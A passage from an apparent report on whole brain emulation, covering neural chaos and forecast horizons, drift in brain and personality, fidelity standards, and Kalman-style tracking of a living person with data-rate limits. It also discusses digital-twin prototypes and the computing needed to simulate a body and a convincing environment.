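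In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) then varied how sharply the spikes began. When the onset was sharp, the networks were nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos. They think real cortical neurons work this way. If the woman's do, the horizon would vary from moment to moment, and a copy might follow her closely for a while and then diverge from her during a single burst.

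The firing rates and spike irregularity hardly changed even when the amount of chaos did. Two models of the woman's brain could therefore match her recorded firing statistics equally well, even if one diverged from her far faster than the other.

Larger models behave similarly. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a review, describes an early simulation of the whole human cortex by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman that was chaotic and extremely sensitive to its starting state. The review lists this sensitivity among the model's shortcomings. In an emulation, it would be a shortcoming only if the real cortex lacked it. If the woman's brain is chaotic, a copy that always returned to the same path after a small disturbance would be inaccurate.

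Strong inputs can make a chaotic network respond reliably for a time. In *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012), single cells in strongly chaotic model networks responded to a changing input with periods of very precise timing, separated by less reliable ones. Real neurons can be more precise than London's experiment might suggest. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from the same whisker area in mice that were actively touching objects. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if the spikes came at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. So if the woman and her copy both heard a door slam, the first response in their sensory areas might be very similar, even though the rest of their brain activity had nothing in common.

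Another way to look for the horizon is to forecast a real brain's activity. For ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 71,721 neurons in one zebrafish larva for about two hours while it watched moving patterns and flashes of light. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of this activity and predicts the next half-minute. Most models beat a simple forecast that repeats each neuron's recent average. But 32 steps ahead, at the end of the half-minute, only 53 of 120 runs with the short history beat a lookup table of the fish's usual response to each pattern. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory.

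In *POCO*, Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) predicted neural activity up to about 15 seconds ahead in zebrafish, mice and roundworms. They scored each model against a forecast that repeats the last measurement, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect prediction. Their own model, trained on several animals of a species at once, scored between 0.21 and 0.53 on five datasets. It scored lowest on the roundworms, whose recordings covered fewer than 140 neurons each, so a small nervous system isn't necessarily easy to predict.

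A free-running emulation has to work from its own earlier output. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the model took its own predictions as input, as if they were measurements. It remained stable, and its error grew less than linearly with time. This is consistent with exponential growth, which applies to tiny errors. The forecasts probably began with errors already too large to grow much further.

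It is unclear how much better such forecasts can become. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system for automated research that designed a model for the one-step version of ZAPBench. The model used 1/190 of the computing power of the best human design and had the same error, 0.0182. This could mean both models are close to the limit set by noise in the brain, but Lueckmann and colleagues say nobody knows where that limit is.

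None of these forecasts predicts single spikes. The microscope detects calcium, which rises and falls much more slowly than a neuron's voltage, and in ZAPBench it imaged the brain only about once every 0.9 seconds. Models can predict this signal several seconds ahead partly because it changes slowly. The forecasting models also aren't emulations, since they learn patterns in the recordings without representing how the neurons produce them. Their failures reflect the limits of current methods and data as well as any limit on how predictable the fish's brain activity is.

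### Days to weeks

The slower parts of the state change too, including the synapses recorded in the snapshot. In 2015, Alessio Attardo and colleagues tracked dendritic spines in the hippocampus of live mice. Spines are small bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses form, and the hippocampus is important for new memories. The team estimated that spines there last one to two weeks on average, so nearly all of them would be replaced within about six weeks. Many spines in the neocortex last far longer.

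The neurons that represent a given thing can also change. In a 2021 study, Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded neurons in the smell-processing cortex of mice for weeks. On any one day, the activity was enough to tell odours apart, but the accuracy of a simple decoder trained on the first day had fallen almost to chance by day 32. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the change, but it sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

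Such changes needn't affect the animal's behavior. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues tracked neurons in the parietal cortex for a month while mice navigated a virtual maze they had already learned. The neurons that carried information about the maze changed from day to day, but the mice kept performing well, and the population's overall activity had similar statistics each day. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, but this report doesn't count it as drift because it happens in healthy brains.

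These findings come from mice, and the rates may differ in people. But if human brains change in a similar way, a neuron-by-neuron comparison would be the wrong test of a copy after a month. The woman herself might fail it against her own scan, because her neurons would respond differently to the smell of the old kitchen even though she would still recognise it. The copy's neurons would also have changed, but differently from hers.

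### Decades

Over decades, people's personalities change. Psychologists usually measure this by giving the same group of people a questionnaire twice, years apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their exact position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 such studies in 2000. Over about seven years, the average correlation was 0.64 for people aged around 30 and 0.74 for those between 50 and 70. In a larger analysis in 2022, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues found little further increase after age 25, but they too found that adults mostly keep their relative positions over periods of this length.

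The correlations are much lower over a lifetime. In 2019, Rodica Damian and colleagues reported on 1,795 Americans who completed a personality questionnaire in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. On each trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

A Scottish study covered an even longer period. Teachers had rated 1,208 children at about age 14, and Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 of them at age 77. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics, although a more complex analysis found that one of them, steadiness of mood, was somewhat stable. Part of the difference from the American study probably comes from who did the rating, since the teachers couldn't rate the same people again 63 years later.

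These studies compare people with their own younger selves, whereas the brother wants to compare two people who share a younger self. The studies' correlations can still be used for a rough estimate. If a large group of people were copied, and the later scores of both the originals and the copies correlated at r with their scores on the day of the scan, then the originals' later scores would correlate with the copies' at r², provided the changes in the two groups were unrelated. For r = 0.74, that gives about 0.55 after seven years. For r = 0.31, it gives about 0.1 after fifty years, when the brother could learn very little about his sister's personality from a copy.

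The assumption that the woman and her copy change in unrelated ways is too pessimistic. They start with the same genes, habits and memories, which would steer some of their later changes in the same direction. But half a century in a virtual office might change someone more than an ordinary life does, and no study has followed anyone through anything like that.

Broad traits also don't predict particular opinions well. The woman's scores on a personality questionnaire might have stayed nearly the same while she changed her mind about the house.

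### Staying within the original's range

Because of chaos, Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They note in a footnote that even three neurons can form a chaotic system. But brains are already noisy, and people can still think. If the model's errors are smaller than the noise, its path should be practically indistinguishable from one the brain might have taken.

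This is a sensible answer to chaos, but an error smaller than the noise can still matter if it always points the same way. Random pushes partly cancel out, so after n steps they typically add up to about σ√n, where σ is the size of one push. A constant bias b adds up to bn, which exceeds the noise once n is greater than (σ/b)². A bias one-hundredth the size of the noise would do so after 10,000 steps. Many processes in the brain pull quantities back towards a normal level, which would stop some errors from accumulating, but they might not stop a slight error in the learning rule. A copy could stay within the woman's range for an afternoon and drift out of it over several years.

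The roadmap's answer replaces trajectory fidelity with distributional fidelity, and the two can favour different models. Suppose again that the woman would refuse to sell the house on ninety mornings out of a hundred and waver on the other ten. A program that always refused would match her answer 90% of the time. A copy that refused as often as she did, but independently of her, would match her only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The program predicts her answers better, but the copy is more like her because it sometimes wavers too.

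Brain forecasts have the same problem. A model minimises its average absolute error by predicting the middle of the possible outcomes. Far enough ahead, its forecasts flatten into an average that a living brain might never produce. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their error measure gives little information about the distribution of activity. They suggest adding scores for probabilistic forecasts and checks on whether the predicted activity fluctuates as real activity does.

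*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) takes the other approach and proposes training models only to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour. It defines a model's capacity as how accurately it predicts the source. This measure works over short periods, but beyond the horizon a copy of the woman would score worse for being as changeable as she is.

### Climate fidelity

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes using both standards, one after the other. A copy should match the original's trajectory over short periods and her "climate" over long ones. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can say how often it rains at that time of year. For a person, Brunet defines the climate as a conditional probability:

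P(response | history, context)

This is how likely each response is, given the person's whole history and her current situation. These conditions are important because two people with the same overall habits can still be very different. Two women might each turn down half the requests they receive, one mostly refusing her family and the other mostly refusing her employer. A copy that matched only the overall rate could be a copy of either woman.

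Brunet's paper is a conceptual proposal with a plan for experiments but no results yet. It is mainly about AI imitations of someone's personality, which needn't model a brain. He uses chaos only as an analogy and doesn't claim that a person's life is chaotic in the mathematical sense.

The proposal separates two kinds of divergence. One is harmless forking, in which the copy and the woman become different people because they have different experiences, much as identical twins do. Brunet doesn't count this against the copy, because the woman would also have become a different person if her life had gone differently. The copy that loses interest in the house because it has made a life elsewhere has probably forked.

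The other kind is structural divergence, in which the copy stops developing as a person would. Suppose the company running the copy restores it from a backup whenever it makes a major mistake. If the copy loses its savings on a bad investment, the company returns the money and erases the episode. The woman would have become more careful after such a loss, and perhaps slower to trust people, but the copy might not, because it has its money back and doesn't remember losing it. Brunet thinks structural divergence would be the more serious failure, and that even someone who never knew the woman might eventually notice it.

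Brunet presents this as a conjecture, having withdrawn an earlier version that he called a theorem. The conjecture depends on four assumptions. The copy must know something about whether its operators can reset it, and this knowledge must affect its behaviour. Events must have lasting consequences for things it cares about. The people judging it must be able to question it over a long time. And there must be no easy way to fake the caution and commitment that come from living with consequences. Brunet accepts that the conjecture would be false if a copy could fake these well indefinitely.

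For a true emulation, the two kinds are harder to distinguish than he suggests. The history in P(response | history, context) includes what the copy knows about its own situation. If the woman learned that somebody would undo all her mistakes, she might become reckless too. A reckless copy would then be responding as she would have, and its climate would be right. It would have diverged structurally only if she wouldn't have become reckless in the same situation. Nobody could check which is true against her life, because no living person has ever been restored from a backup.

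The same difficulty affects the whole proposal. The woman lives only one life, so nobody can observe the others she might have led. Strictly speaking, even a single probability cannot be measured, because her full history never repeats and each combination of history and context yields at most one response. To get a frequency such as ninety mornings out of a hundred, someone has to decide which mornings count as comparable, and that decision is part of a model of her. Brunet acknowledges that the climate has to be estimated from a limited number of repetitions plus a model, and says any claim of fidelity should state the model's assumptions.

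If the woman refuses 90% of the time and the copy 70%, an examiner would need about 26 independent answers from her, on average, before the evidence favoured 90% over 70% by 20 to 1, even with agreement on which mornings are comparable. Her answers might not be independent, though, because she would remember being asked and by the tenth morning might refuse out of irritation. People's answers to the same survey vary somewhat even two weeks apart, so some of the apparent mismatch would be her own variability.

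Brunet goes too far, however, when he calls it a category error to compare a copy with what the original did six months later. What she did is one sample from the distribution the copy is supposed to match. If she keeps doing things that the copy's distribution gives a 1% chance, the distribution is probably wrong. The scoring rules Brunet himself recommends rely on this kind of comparison.

A badly chosen model could also make the test too easy. If it allowed for almost any change of character over ten years, almost any copy would count as someone the woman could have become. If the clinic used the same model of her learning to build the copy and to estimate her range, the copy would pass even when the model was wrong. The clinic would have to estimate the range from other evidence, such as her behaviour in the years after the scan or the lives of people similar to her. If the scan was destructive,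 it would have only the evidence from other people's lives.

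## Keeping an emulation in step with a living person

While the woman is alive, the clinic can measure her again and correct the emulation instead of guessing how she would develop. Weather forecasters correct their models in the same way. The atmosphere is chaotic, so every detailed forecast eventually fails, but forecasters can follow the real weather indefinitely because new observations keep arriving. Tracking a person this way would be much harder because so little of a living brain's state can be measured.

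### Predict, measure, compare, correct

Forecasters call the method data assimilation. The model calculates the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and instruments then measure the real atmosphere. Software compares the readings with the model's predictions and moves the model's state part of the way towards matching the readings. The next forecast starts from the corrected state.

A standard formula for the correction is the Kalman update:

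X_new = X_pred + K(z − H·X_pred)

X_pred is the predicted state, z is the measurement, and H converts a state into the reading it should produce. The bracket is the difference between the actual and expected readings. K, the gain, sets how much this difference changes the estimate. It is larger when the prediction is less certain and the instrument more precise. For a single quantity measured directly, K = P/(P + R), where P and R are the error variances of the prediction and the measurement.

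Suppose the emulation predicts that the woman's wish to keep the house is 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a variance of 100. She answers 60, but she is tired that day, so the clinic gives her answer a variance of 300. The gain is 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25, and the corrected estimate is 75. With a gain of 1, the emulation would adopt every answer and so track her moods as closely as her opinions, while with a gain of 0 it would ignore her answers and be free-running.

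In a model with many variables, K is a table of numbers, and it also adjusts quantities that nobody measured. Pressure readings can correct a weather model's winds because the model contains the relation between the two. Similarly, an answer about the house could change the emulation's estimate of how the woman feels about her father's illness. The accuracy of these indirect corrections depends on how well the model represents such relations.

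The National Academies include this kind of updating in their definition of a digital twin. A static model can also mimic a system and make predictions, but its data come from one period, so it goes out of date as the original changes. NASA reports from around 2010, where the term "digital twin" emerged, describe a simulation that would "mirror the life of its flying twin".

The definition also requires information to flow back from the model to the original. A twin of an aircraft engine, for example, might help schedule the engine's maintenance. With a person, this feedback makes the model's accuracy harder to judge. If the emulation advised the woman to keep the house and she did, the two would agree partly because of the advice, but the software would count the agreement as evidence of an accurate prediction. The feedback can instead go only to the sensors, with the model determining what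 they measure next. An emulation could ask the question whose answer it was least able to predict. This would affect her less than advice would, though being asked about the house every month might still change how she felt about it.

Corrections can improve the update rule as well as the state. According to the National Academies, many digital twins estimate a system's changing parameters along with its state. If the emulation's update rule is right, the gaps between prediction and measurement should scatter around zero without a pattern. If the woman is a little more attached to the house than predicted, month after month, the rule is probably biased. Such a bias could accumulate unnoticed for years in a free-running emulation, but the clinic can use a tracked emulation's record of errors to adjust the rule.

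An accurate model can also become inaccurate because the original has changed. The National Academies warn that the physical object being modeled may enter states far from any its engineers considered when they first checked the model, and that major changes may require them to rebuild the model. A stroke or a long depression could change a person enough to require this.

### How much information tracking needs

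Corrections have to arrive often enough to offset the growth of errors between them. Control theory gives a minimum rate for this. In the loose wording of *Remote state estimation problem* (2020), the observer must receive information faster than the system generates it. For a deterministic system that runs continuously, the condition is roughly:

R > (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/ln 2 bits per second

The sum covers only the positive Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which small errors grow in each unstable direction. Over a time T, the range of states that the original might be in stretches by a factor of exp(λT) in each of these directions. To restore the earlier precision, a message has to identify which part of the stretched range the original is in. There are exp((λ₁ + λ₂ + …)T) parts, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits the message needs.

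With one unstable direction, λ = 1 per second, a measurement error of 1% and a tolerance of 10%, the error reaches the tolerance after ln(10) ≈ 2.3 seconds. The clinic would have to correct the emulation at least that often. Each correction reduces the error tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, so the rate is about 1.44 bits per second. An instrument ten times more precise would allow 4.6 seconds between corrections, but each correction would need 6.6 bits, so the rate would stay the same. A thousand such directions would need about 1,440 bits per second.

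In *On optimal coding of non-linear dynamical systems*, Kawan and Yüksel (2017) proved versions of the result for deterministic nonlinear systems, under technical conditions. In one of their examples, part of the state is an angle that doubles at every step. If an observer writes the angle as a binary fraction of a full turn, such as 0.1011, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the first digit drops out because it then counts whole turns. The observer therefore loses one known digit per step and needs one new bit to replace it.

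More demanding goals can require more information. Kawan and Yüksel note that the required rate can be higher if the error must always stay within a fixed multiple of its starting size. In *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*, Kawan (2016) considers an estimate that must become steadily more accurate. In one example, errors in a stable system shrink by themselves at a rate of 1 per second. If they must shrink at 2 per second, the observer still needs about 1.44 bits per second. So a clinic trying to improve a poor model of the woman would need more information than one only trying to keep a good model accurate.

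A brain would probably need more than the formula gives, because the theorem leaves out noise. Measurements of a noisy brain must also capture random events that can't be calculated from its earlier state. Kawan and Yüksel obtained negative results in previous work with noisy systems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) adds that a growth rate estimated over a short period isn't necessarily the threshold for a nonlinear system with feedback, and a person acting in the world is such a system.

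Monteforte and Wolf's model networks lost about one bit of information about their earlier state per spike per neuron. If the woman's 86 billion neurons behaved like that and each fired once a second, tracking her spikes would take at least 86 billion bits per second. This estimate extends a simple model far beyond what they tested, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain. Still, tracking every spike seems unrealistic, and the brother doesn't need it. He would be satisfied with an emulation that kept up with the slower-changing parts of his sister's state, such as her memories, habits and opinions.

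### What the clinic could measure

The woman's speech and actions are the easiest things to record. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for instance, types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

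These figures count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. To track a person, the clinic would want some of these discarded details. If the woman hesitates before saying that she wants to keep the house, the pause doesn't change her answer, but it might be the first sign that she is changing her mind. A full video of her would therefore provide more than 10 bits of useful information per second, though nobody knows how much of it would concern the slow part of her state.

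That state is large. Zheng and Meister estimate that a human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and allow 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. A record of her behaviour that grew at 10 bits per second would take about 1.6 million years to reach that size.

The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because Zheng and Meister consider 50 terabytes a vast overestimate of what the brain needs to store. A person who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the whole genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They accept that unconscious learning might bypass this limit but have found no convincing account of how. If they are right, everything the woman has learned would fit on a cheap memory stick, and a complete record of her lifetime's behaviour might be about as large.

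A diary would contain far fewer bits. If she wrote 300 words a day for fifty years, at five characters a word and one bit per character, it would contain about 27 million bits, or 3.4 megabytes, which is less than a thousandth of the 4 gigabytes.

A longer diary wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a diary records only some of the outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)), and many different brain states x(t) can produce the same output. Suppose the woman remembers a quarrel between her parents but never writes about it or about anything it affected. A version of her without the memory would have written the same diary. More pages of the same kind can't distinguish the two versions, but a single question about the quarrel might, and her brother can ask it while she is alive.

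The data-rate theorem also assumes a better source of information than a person. In Kawan and Yüksel's set-up, the sender sees the whole state and can choose the most useful bits to transmit. The woman can't inspect her synapses, and most of what she says in a day is about lunch, work and the weather. A thousand bits of her conversation may contain only a few that distinguish her from other people, or from herself a month ago.

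Recording her brain directly would provide many more bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that even a cortical neuron that fires only a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. About 150 neurons could therefore supply the 1,440 bits per second in the toy example. But most of those bits would describe the signals those neurons were receiving, and the clinic would need to know about the rest of the brain.

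Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once and that calcium imaging has reached about a million in the mouse cortex. No method has recorded more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Scanners outside the skull can cover the whole human brain, but they blur together the activity of huge numbers of cells.

Even a complete recording of neural activity might not reveal the connections behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, since more than one set may fit the data. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by stimulating chosen neurons and seeing how the others respond. In animals they often do this with light, after genetically altering the neurons, but most healthy people would not accept this procedure just to be copied.

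A synapse-level wiring map would give a tracked emulation a good first state, but making one destroys the brain that was supposed to supply the corrections. Unless someone invents a harmless scan of similar detail, the emulation would have to start as a model of a typical human brain and rely on corrections alone to make it match the woman's.

Mitelut conjectures that models trained only on prediction could reproduce an animal, perhaps including its conscious states, without anyone mapping its circuits. As a first step, he proposes recording 15 rodents continuously for two years at 128 places in each brain, a thousand times a second. This would give on the order of 100 trillion data points, which he compares with the estimated training data of GPT-4.

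The comparison overstates how much the recordings would contain, because brain signals a thousandth of a second apart are usually very similar. Pooling data from 15 animals would also train the model mostly on what rodents have in common. An individual emulation would need the details specific to one animal, and two years of recording might never include the situations that reveal them.

### When shared input brings two systems together

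So far, the emulation has had to learn everything about the woman from measurements of her state. If she also wore cameras and microphones, the emulation could receive the same sights and sounds as she does, and some of the differences between them might shrink without correction.

This can happen even in chaotic systems. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, are a standard example:

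dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here z is the third variable of the model and no longer a measurement. Two copies started from slightly different states soon have nothing in common. But suppose the second copy receives x from the first at every moment and calculates only its own y and z. Call the gaps between the two copies a (for y) and b (for z). Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives:

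da/dt = −xb − a

db/dt = xa − (8/3)b

The total gap, a² + b², then changes at the rate −2a² − (16/3)b². The terms containing x cancel, and the rate is negative unless both gaps are zero. The second copy therefore converges on the first from any starting point and recovers two variables that nobody measured. Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll reported this kind of synchronisation in 1990.

The example is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the second copy continuously receives the exact value of x, which amounts to an unlimited number of bits. Even with the exact value of x, the copies converge only because small differences in y and z shrink when x is shared. Both copies must also follow the same equations. If the second had 29 where the first has 28, the gap would no longer shrink to zero.

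Neurons can respond very consistently to the same input. Zheng and Meister cite evidence that a single optic nerve fibre can signal its preferred visual feature to within a millisecond. They also suggest that some apparent noise may be a response to something the experimenter can't control, such as an itch on a monkey's head. If so, an emulation with access to the woman's itches as well as her eyes and ears might match her early sensory activity more closely than laboratory recordings suggest.

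The input would also carry information about her choices. When she turns to look at a damp patch on the ceiling, the emulation's view turns too, even if the emulation would have looked elsewhere. A clinic could measure each such mismatch and use it to correct the emulation.

Shared input would do less to align memories and opinions. Differences in long-term memory are stored in the synapses, and hearing the same sentence doesn't remove them. It can even increase disagreement. Suppose the brother has broken a promise to his sister, and the emulation has no record of it. When he next offers to pay for the roof, she doubts him but the emulation thinks he is being generous, so they disagree about him more than before.

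### Proposals for lifelong updating

The idea of correcting a model of a person throughout their life dates back to at least the 1990s. In *Emmortality* (1996), the clinical psychologist Chris Stout described a program that would emulate its user and take the user's place after death. He intended it for the people left behind, who might ask it what a dead grandfather would have advised. He didn't expect the grandfather himself to live on in it.

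The program would read whatever online news its user read, keep a record of the user's browsing, and store the results of psychological tests. From time to time, the program and the user would both answer random questions about various situations. Software would compare the answers and adjust the program to match the user better. *Emmortality* calls this an ongoing Turing test with "benevolent cheating opportunities".

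This is the forecaster's loop applied to behaviour. The random questions improve on a diary because they can reach subjects the user would never bring up, but they gather information slowly. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so twenty a day for fifty years would give at most 365,000 bits, about 46 kilobytes. Correcting an answer also doesn't correct the reason for it. If the program predicts that the woman will sell and she says no, it could infer that she loves the house or that she distrusts estate agents. Either inference would fix the answer, but the two would lead to different predictions the next time the family argued about money. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition the program would be a simulation, since nothing in the procedure makes it reproduce how the user's brain works.

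Recent personal digital twins use language models. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of a virtual town where people's twins can chat with other users and, eventually, work for companies. The system uses conversation to estimate a profile of each user with 22 dimensions, including personality traits, loneliness and emotional state. A language model then plays the person the profile describes, using stored memories of past conversations.

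For numerical traits, the system uses a one-variable Kalman update. It treats each new estimate as a measurement whose variance is 1 minus the system's confidence in it, with a minimum of 0.001. If the current estimate of the woman's extraversion is 0.60 with a variance of 0.04, and a new conversation yields an estimate of 0.80 with a confidence of 0.84, the gain is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. The estimate rises to 0.64, and its variance falls to 0.032.

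The variance falls with every observation, and the published formula never raises it. In a weather model, uncertainty grows between measurements because the weather may have changed, but this formula treats a trait as fixed. After a thousand equally reliable observations, the next would move the estimate by only about a thousandth of the gap between it and the new observation. If the woman then became much more withdrawn, a further thousand observations would move the profile only halfway to her new level. That may be acceptable for a trait that changes slowly, but it would be a serious fault in a twin meant to follow someone for decades. Raising the variance after each interval would fix this.

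Lin and colleagues also have to stop the language model from changing when the user hasn't. Models that play a character tend to contradict themselves and abandon the role in long conversations, so the system regularly reminds the model of the profile. The twin needs one mechanism to follow changes in the person and another to resist changes in the software, and each can interfere with the other. For example, a reminder based on last year's profile would make the twin behave more like the user did a year ago.

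The twin's own conversations pose a further risk. Lin and colleagues describe a loop in which simulated interactions provide new behavioural evidence, which then updates the profile. If that evidence comes from the twin and not from the user, it contains no new information about her. Updating on it would make the model more confident but no more accurate, as would happen if a forecaster fed yesterday's forecast back in as an observation.

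The most thorough tracked emulation so far is fictional. The short story *Learning to Be Me* (Egan 1995, first published in 1990) describes a society where almost everyone has a small computer, the "jewel", inside their skull. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain and reads the chemicals in the blood. A second device, the "teacher", monitors a sample of critical neurons, compares the brain's thoughts with the jewel's, and rebuilds the jewel slightly whenever they differ. Most people eventually have surgeons connect the jewel to the body and discard the brain.

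The jewel can start without a brain scan, because decades of correction turn it into a copy of its owner. The teacher changes how the jewel works, not just its current state, so the jewel should need fewer corrections over time. But in the story, the teacher has access to enough of a living brain to detect every wrong thought, and no real clinic has that access.

One morning, the narrator decides to order apples, but his hand orders pineapples instead. He can feel his body but can't move it. He concludes that he is the jewel, that the teacher has broken down, and that he has never controlled the body. Until then, the teacher had corrected his intentions to match the brain's, so he had no reason to notice.

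From then on, the jewel and the brain share every sight and sound, yet they quickly become different people. The brain falls in love with a woman named Cathy, while the jewel, preoccupied with its own situation, barely listens to her. The shared input doesn't keep them alike because only the brain can act on what they see, and this difference affects how each responds to everything that follows.

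Constant correction could hide a poor model, so the surgeons switch off the teacher after connecting the jewel to the body. They then compare the jewel's signals with the brain's for a week before discarding the brain. A clinic could test a real tracked emulation in a similar way, by withholding corrections for a month and then measuring how far the emulation and the person have diverged.

The narrator suspects that the test lasts only a week because the jewel couldn't pass a longer one. The jewel's design deliberately omits the death of neurons as a brain ages. While the teacher is on, it forces the jewel to imitate this decline. Without the teacher, small differences in reaction time would eventually distinguish the jewel from the brain. A short test would miss such slow errors, but a long one would leave the emulation without corrections for much of the original's life.

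### When the corrections stop

If a clinic tracked the woman into old age and she developed dementia, the corrections would remove the emulation's memories as she lost hers. The emulation would still accurately match the living woman, but it would probably not be the one her brother wanted to keep. The clinic could stop the corrections at her diagnosis, or save a snapshot of the emulation and continue tracking. If it stopped the corrections, the emulation would develop without her while she was still alive. Egan's surgeons avoid this choice by operating early.

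After her death, the clinic could preserve her brain and map its synapses, which might allow one last correction to the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same order of work for brain emulation in general, with recordings of activity during life followed by a destructive scan. The map would show connections that could only be inferred from years of recordings. The recordings could help to supply what the map lacks, such as how strongly her neurons responded to one another. Using both would probably be better than using either alone, though the last measurements of her dying brain might reflect her illness more than her character.

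After that there is no new z for the Kalman update, and the emulation becomes free-running. It keeps what it learned from the corrections about how she changes, but its uncertainty about what she would have thought grows each year. Stout's program would continue to receive news of the world and of its user's family after the user's death. This news is an input to the emulation but cannot correct it. The emulation could learn that the family had sold the house and form an opinion about the price, but the woman could no longer say whether she agreed.

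## How much of the surroundings must be emulated

An emulation that no longer receives corrections changes only through its update rule and its inputs. Those inputs come from a body and a world, and the builders have to decide how much of each to emulate. A crude body and a bare virtual room would be enough for the copy to talk to her brother on Monday evening. Following the life the woman would have led over the next ten years might also require modeling her bad knee, and perhaps her brother's employer.

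### The body

A brain exchanges signals with its body through the nerves and the blood. The nerves carry sight, sound, touch and limb position to the brain, and commands back to the muscles. The blood carries nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. People mostly notice this chemistry when it acts on a region such as the hypothalamus and makes them hungry or thirsty. A copy with perfect eyes and ears but unchanging blood would never feel hungry, so it would never get irritable before dinner, even if the person it was copied from always did.

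Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes "brain-centeredness", which means that simulating the brain and only some parts of the body can produce accurate behaviour. They consider it likely that an emulation needs the spinal cord, and somewhat likely that it needs the body's chemistry, which should be fairly simple to model compared with the brain. The body has perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecules (the metabolome), and their concentrations mostly take at least a second to change. If protein interactions mattered too, the model would have to cover around 650,000 of those.

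Zanichelli and colleagues draw the boundary wider, including neurons from roughly the whole body in their minimal brain emulation. That would cover the retina and the clusters of neurons that regulate the internal organs. They leave open whether a faithful emulation needs the entire body, and they note that connecting brain models to a simulated body and surroundings is still not standard practice.

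How good the simulated body has to be depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom call a body adequate if it gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, and convincing if it feels nearly or exactly like the original. By 2008, a model with 200 rigid bones and over 300 ways of moving ran on an ordinary workstation. Soft tissue takes far more computation: one detailed simulation of 30 arm muscles took 240 seconds per frame on one processor. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled this up to the body's roughly 600 muscles and estimated that a complete body would need about 100 trillion calculations per second (100 TFLOPS). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single recent graphics processor can run at that speed.

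It would be harder to give the copy the right body. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that newly started emulations may have to learn to use unfamiliar limbs. MRI scans can help fit a model to one person's muscles and bones, so the clinic could build a close match to the woman's body as it was on the Monday. But her body would have kept changing. If arthritis in her knee would have made the stairs painful within five years, she would have wanted to live somewhere without them. A copy with a permanently healthy knee would lack this reason to sell the house, even with a perfect brain model. Brain-centredness may well hold for an evening's conversation, but over ten years the body causes some of the events that change a person's mind, so a faithful emulation would have to model how this particular body would age.

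### Surroundings that feel real

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish adequate environments from convincing ones. An adequate environment gives the brain emulation enough input for researchers to assess how it behaves. In 2008, they thought that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life could probably already provide one. Karnofsky sets a similar requirement in Cold Takes, saying that a digital person could do most remote work in a simple virtual office with a basic computer. The emulated person can hardly distinguish a convincing environment from reality. Sandberg and Bostrom think this might be necessary only for people's long-term mental well-being. Someone could perhaps adapt to an adequate world but would probably find it confining.

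They estimated the cost of a convincing world one sense at a time:

| Sense | What the computer has to calculate | Estimate from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Interactive images, 30 times a second, that a viewer can't tell from real ones | About 520 to 1,040 TFLOPS, probably too high |
| Hearing | All the vibrations of the air in a room 2 metres long, wide and high | Up to 16 TFLOPS, less with shortcuts |
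| Touch | Forces on the skin, perhaps a thousand times a second | No separate figure |
| Smell and taste | The spread of odours, and the texture of food in the mouth | No separate figure |
| Balance | Fluid movement and gravity in the inner ear | Almost nothing |

The figure for vision is probably too high because it covers complete pictures, while the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze. Their total for all the senses is several hundred TFLOPS. They estimate that a brain model with simple spiking neurons would need a million TFLOPS, and one with detailed electrophysiology ten thousand times more. A convincing world for one person would therefore add less than a thousandth to the computing power needed for even the simpler brain model.

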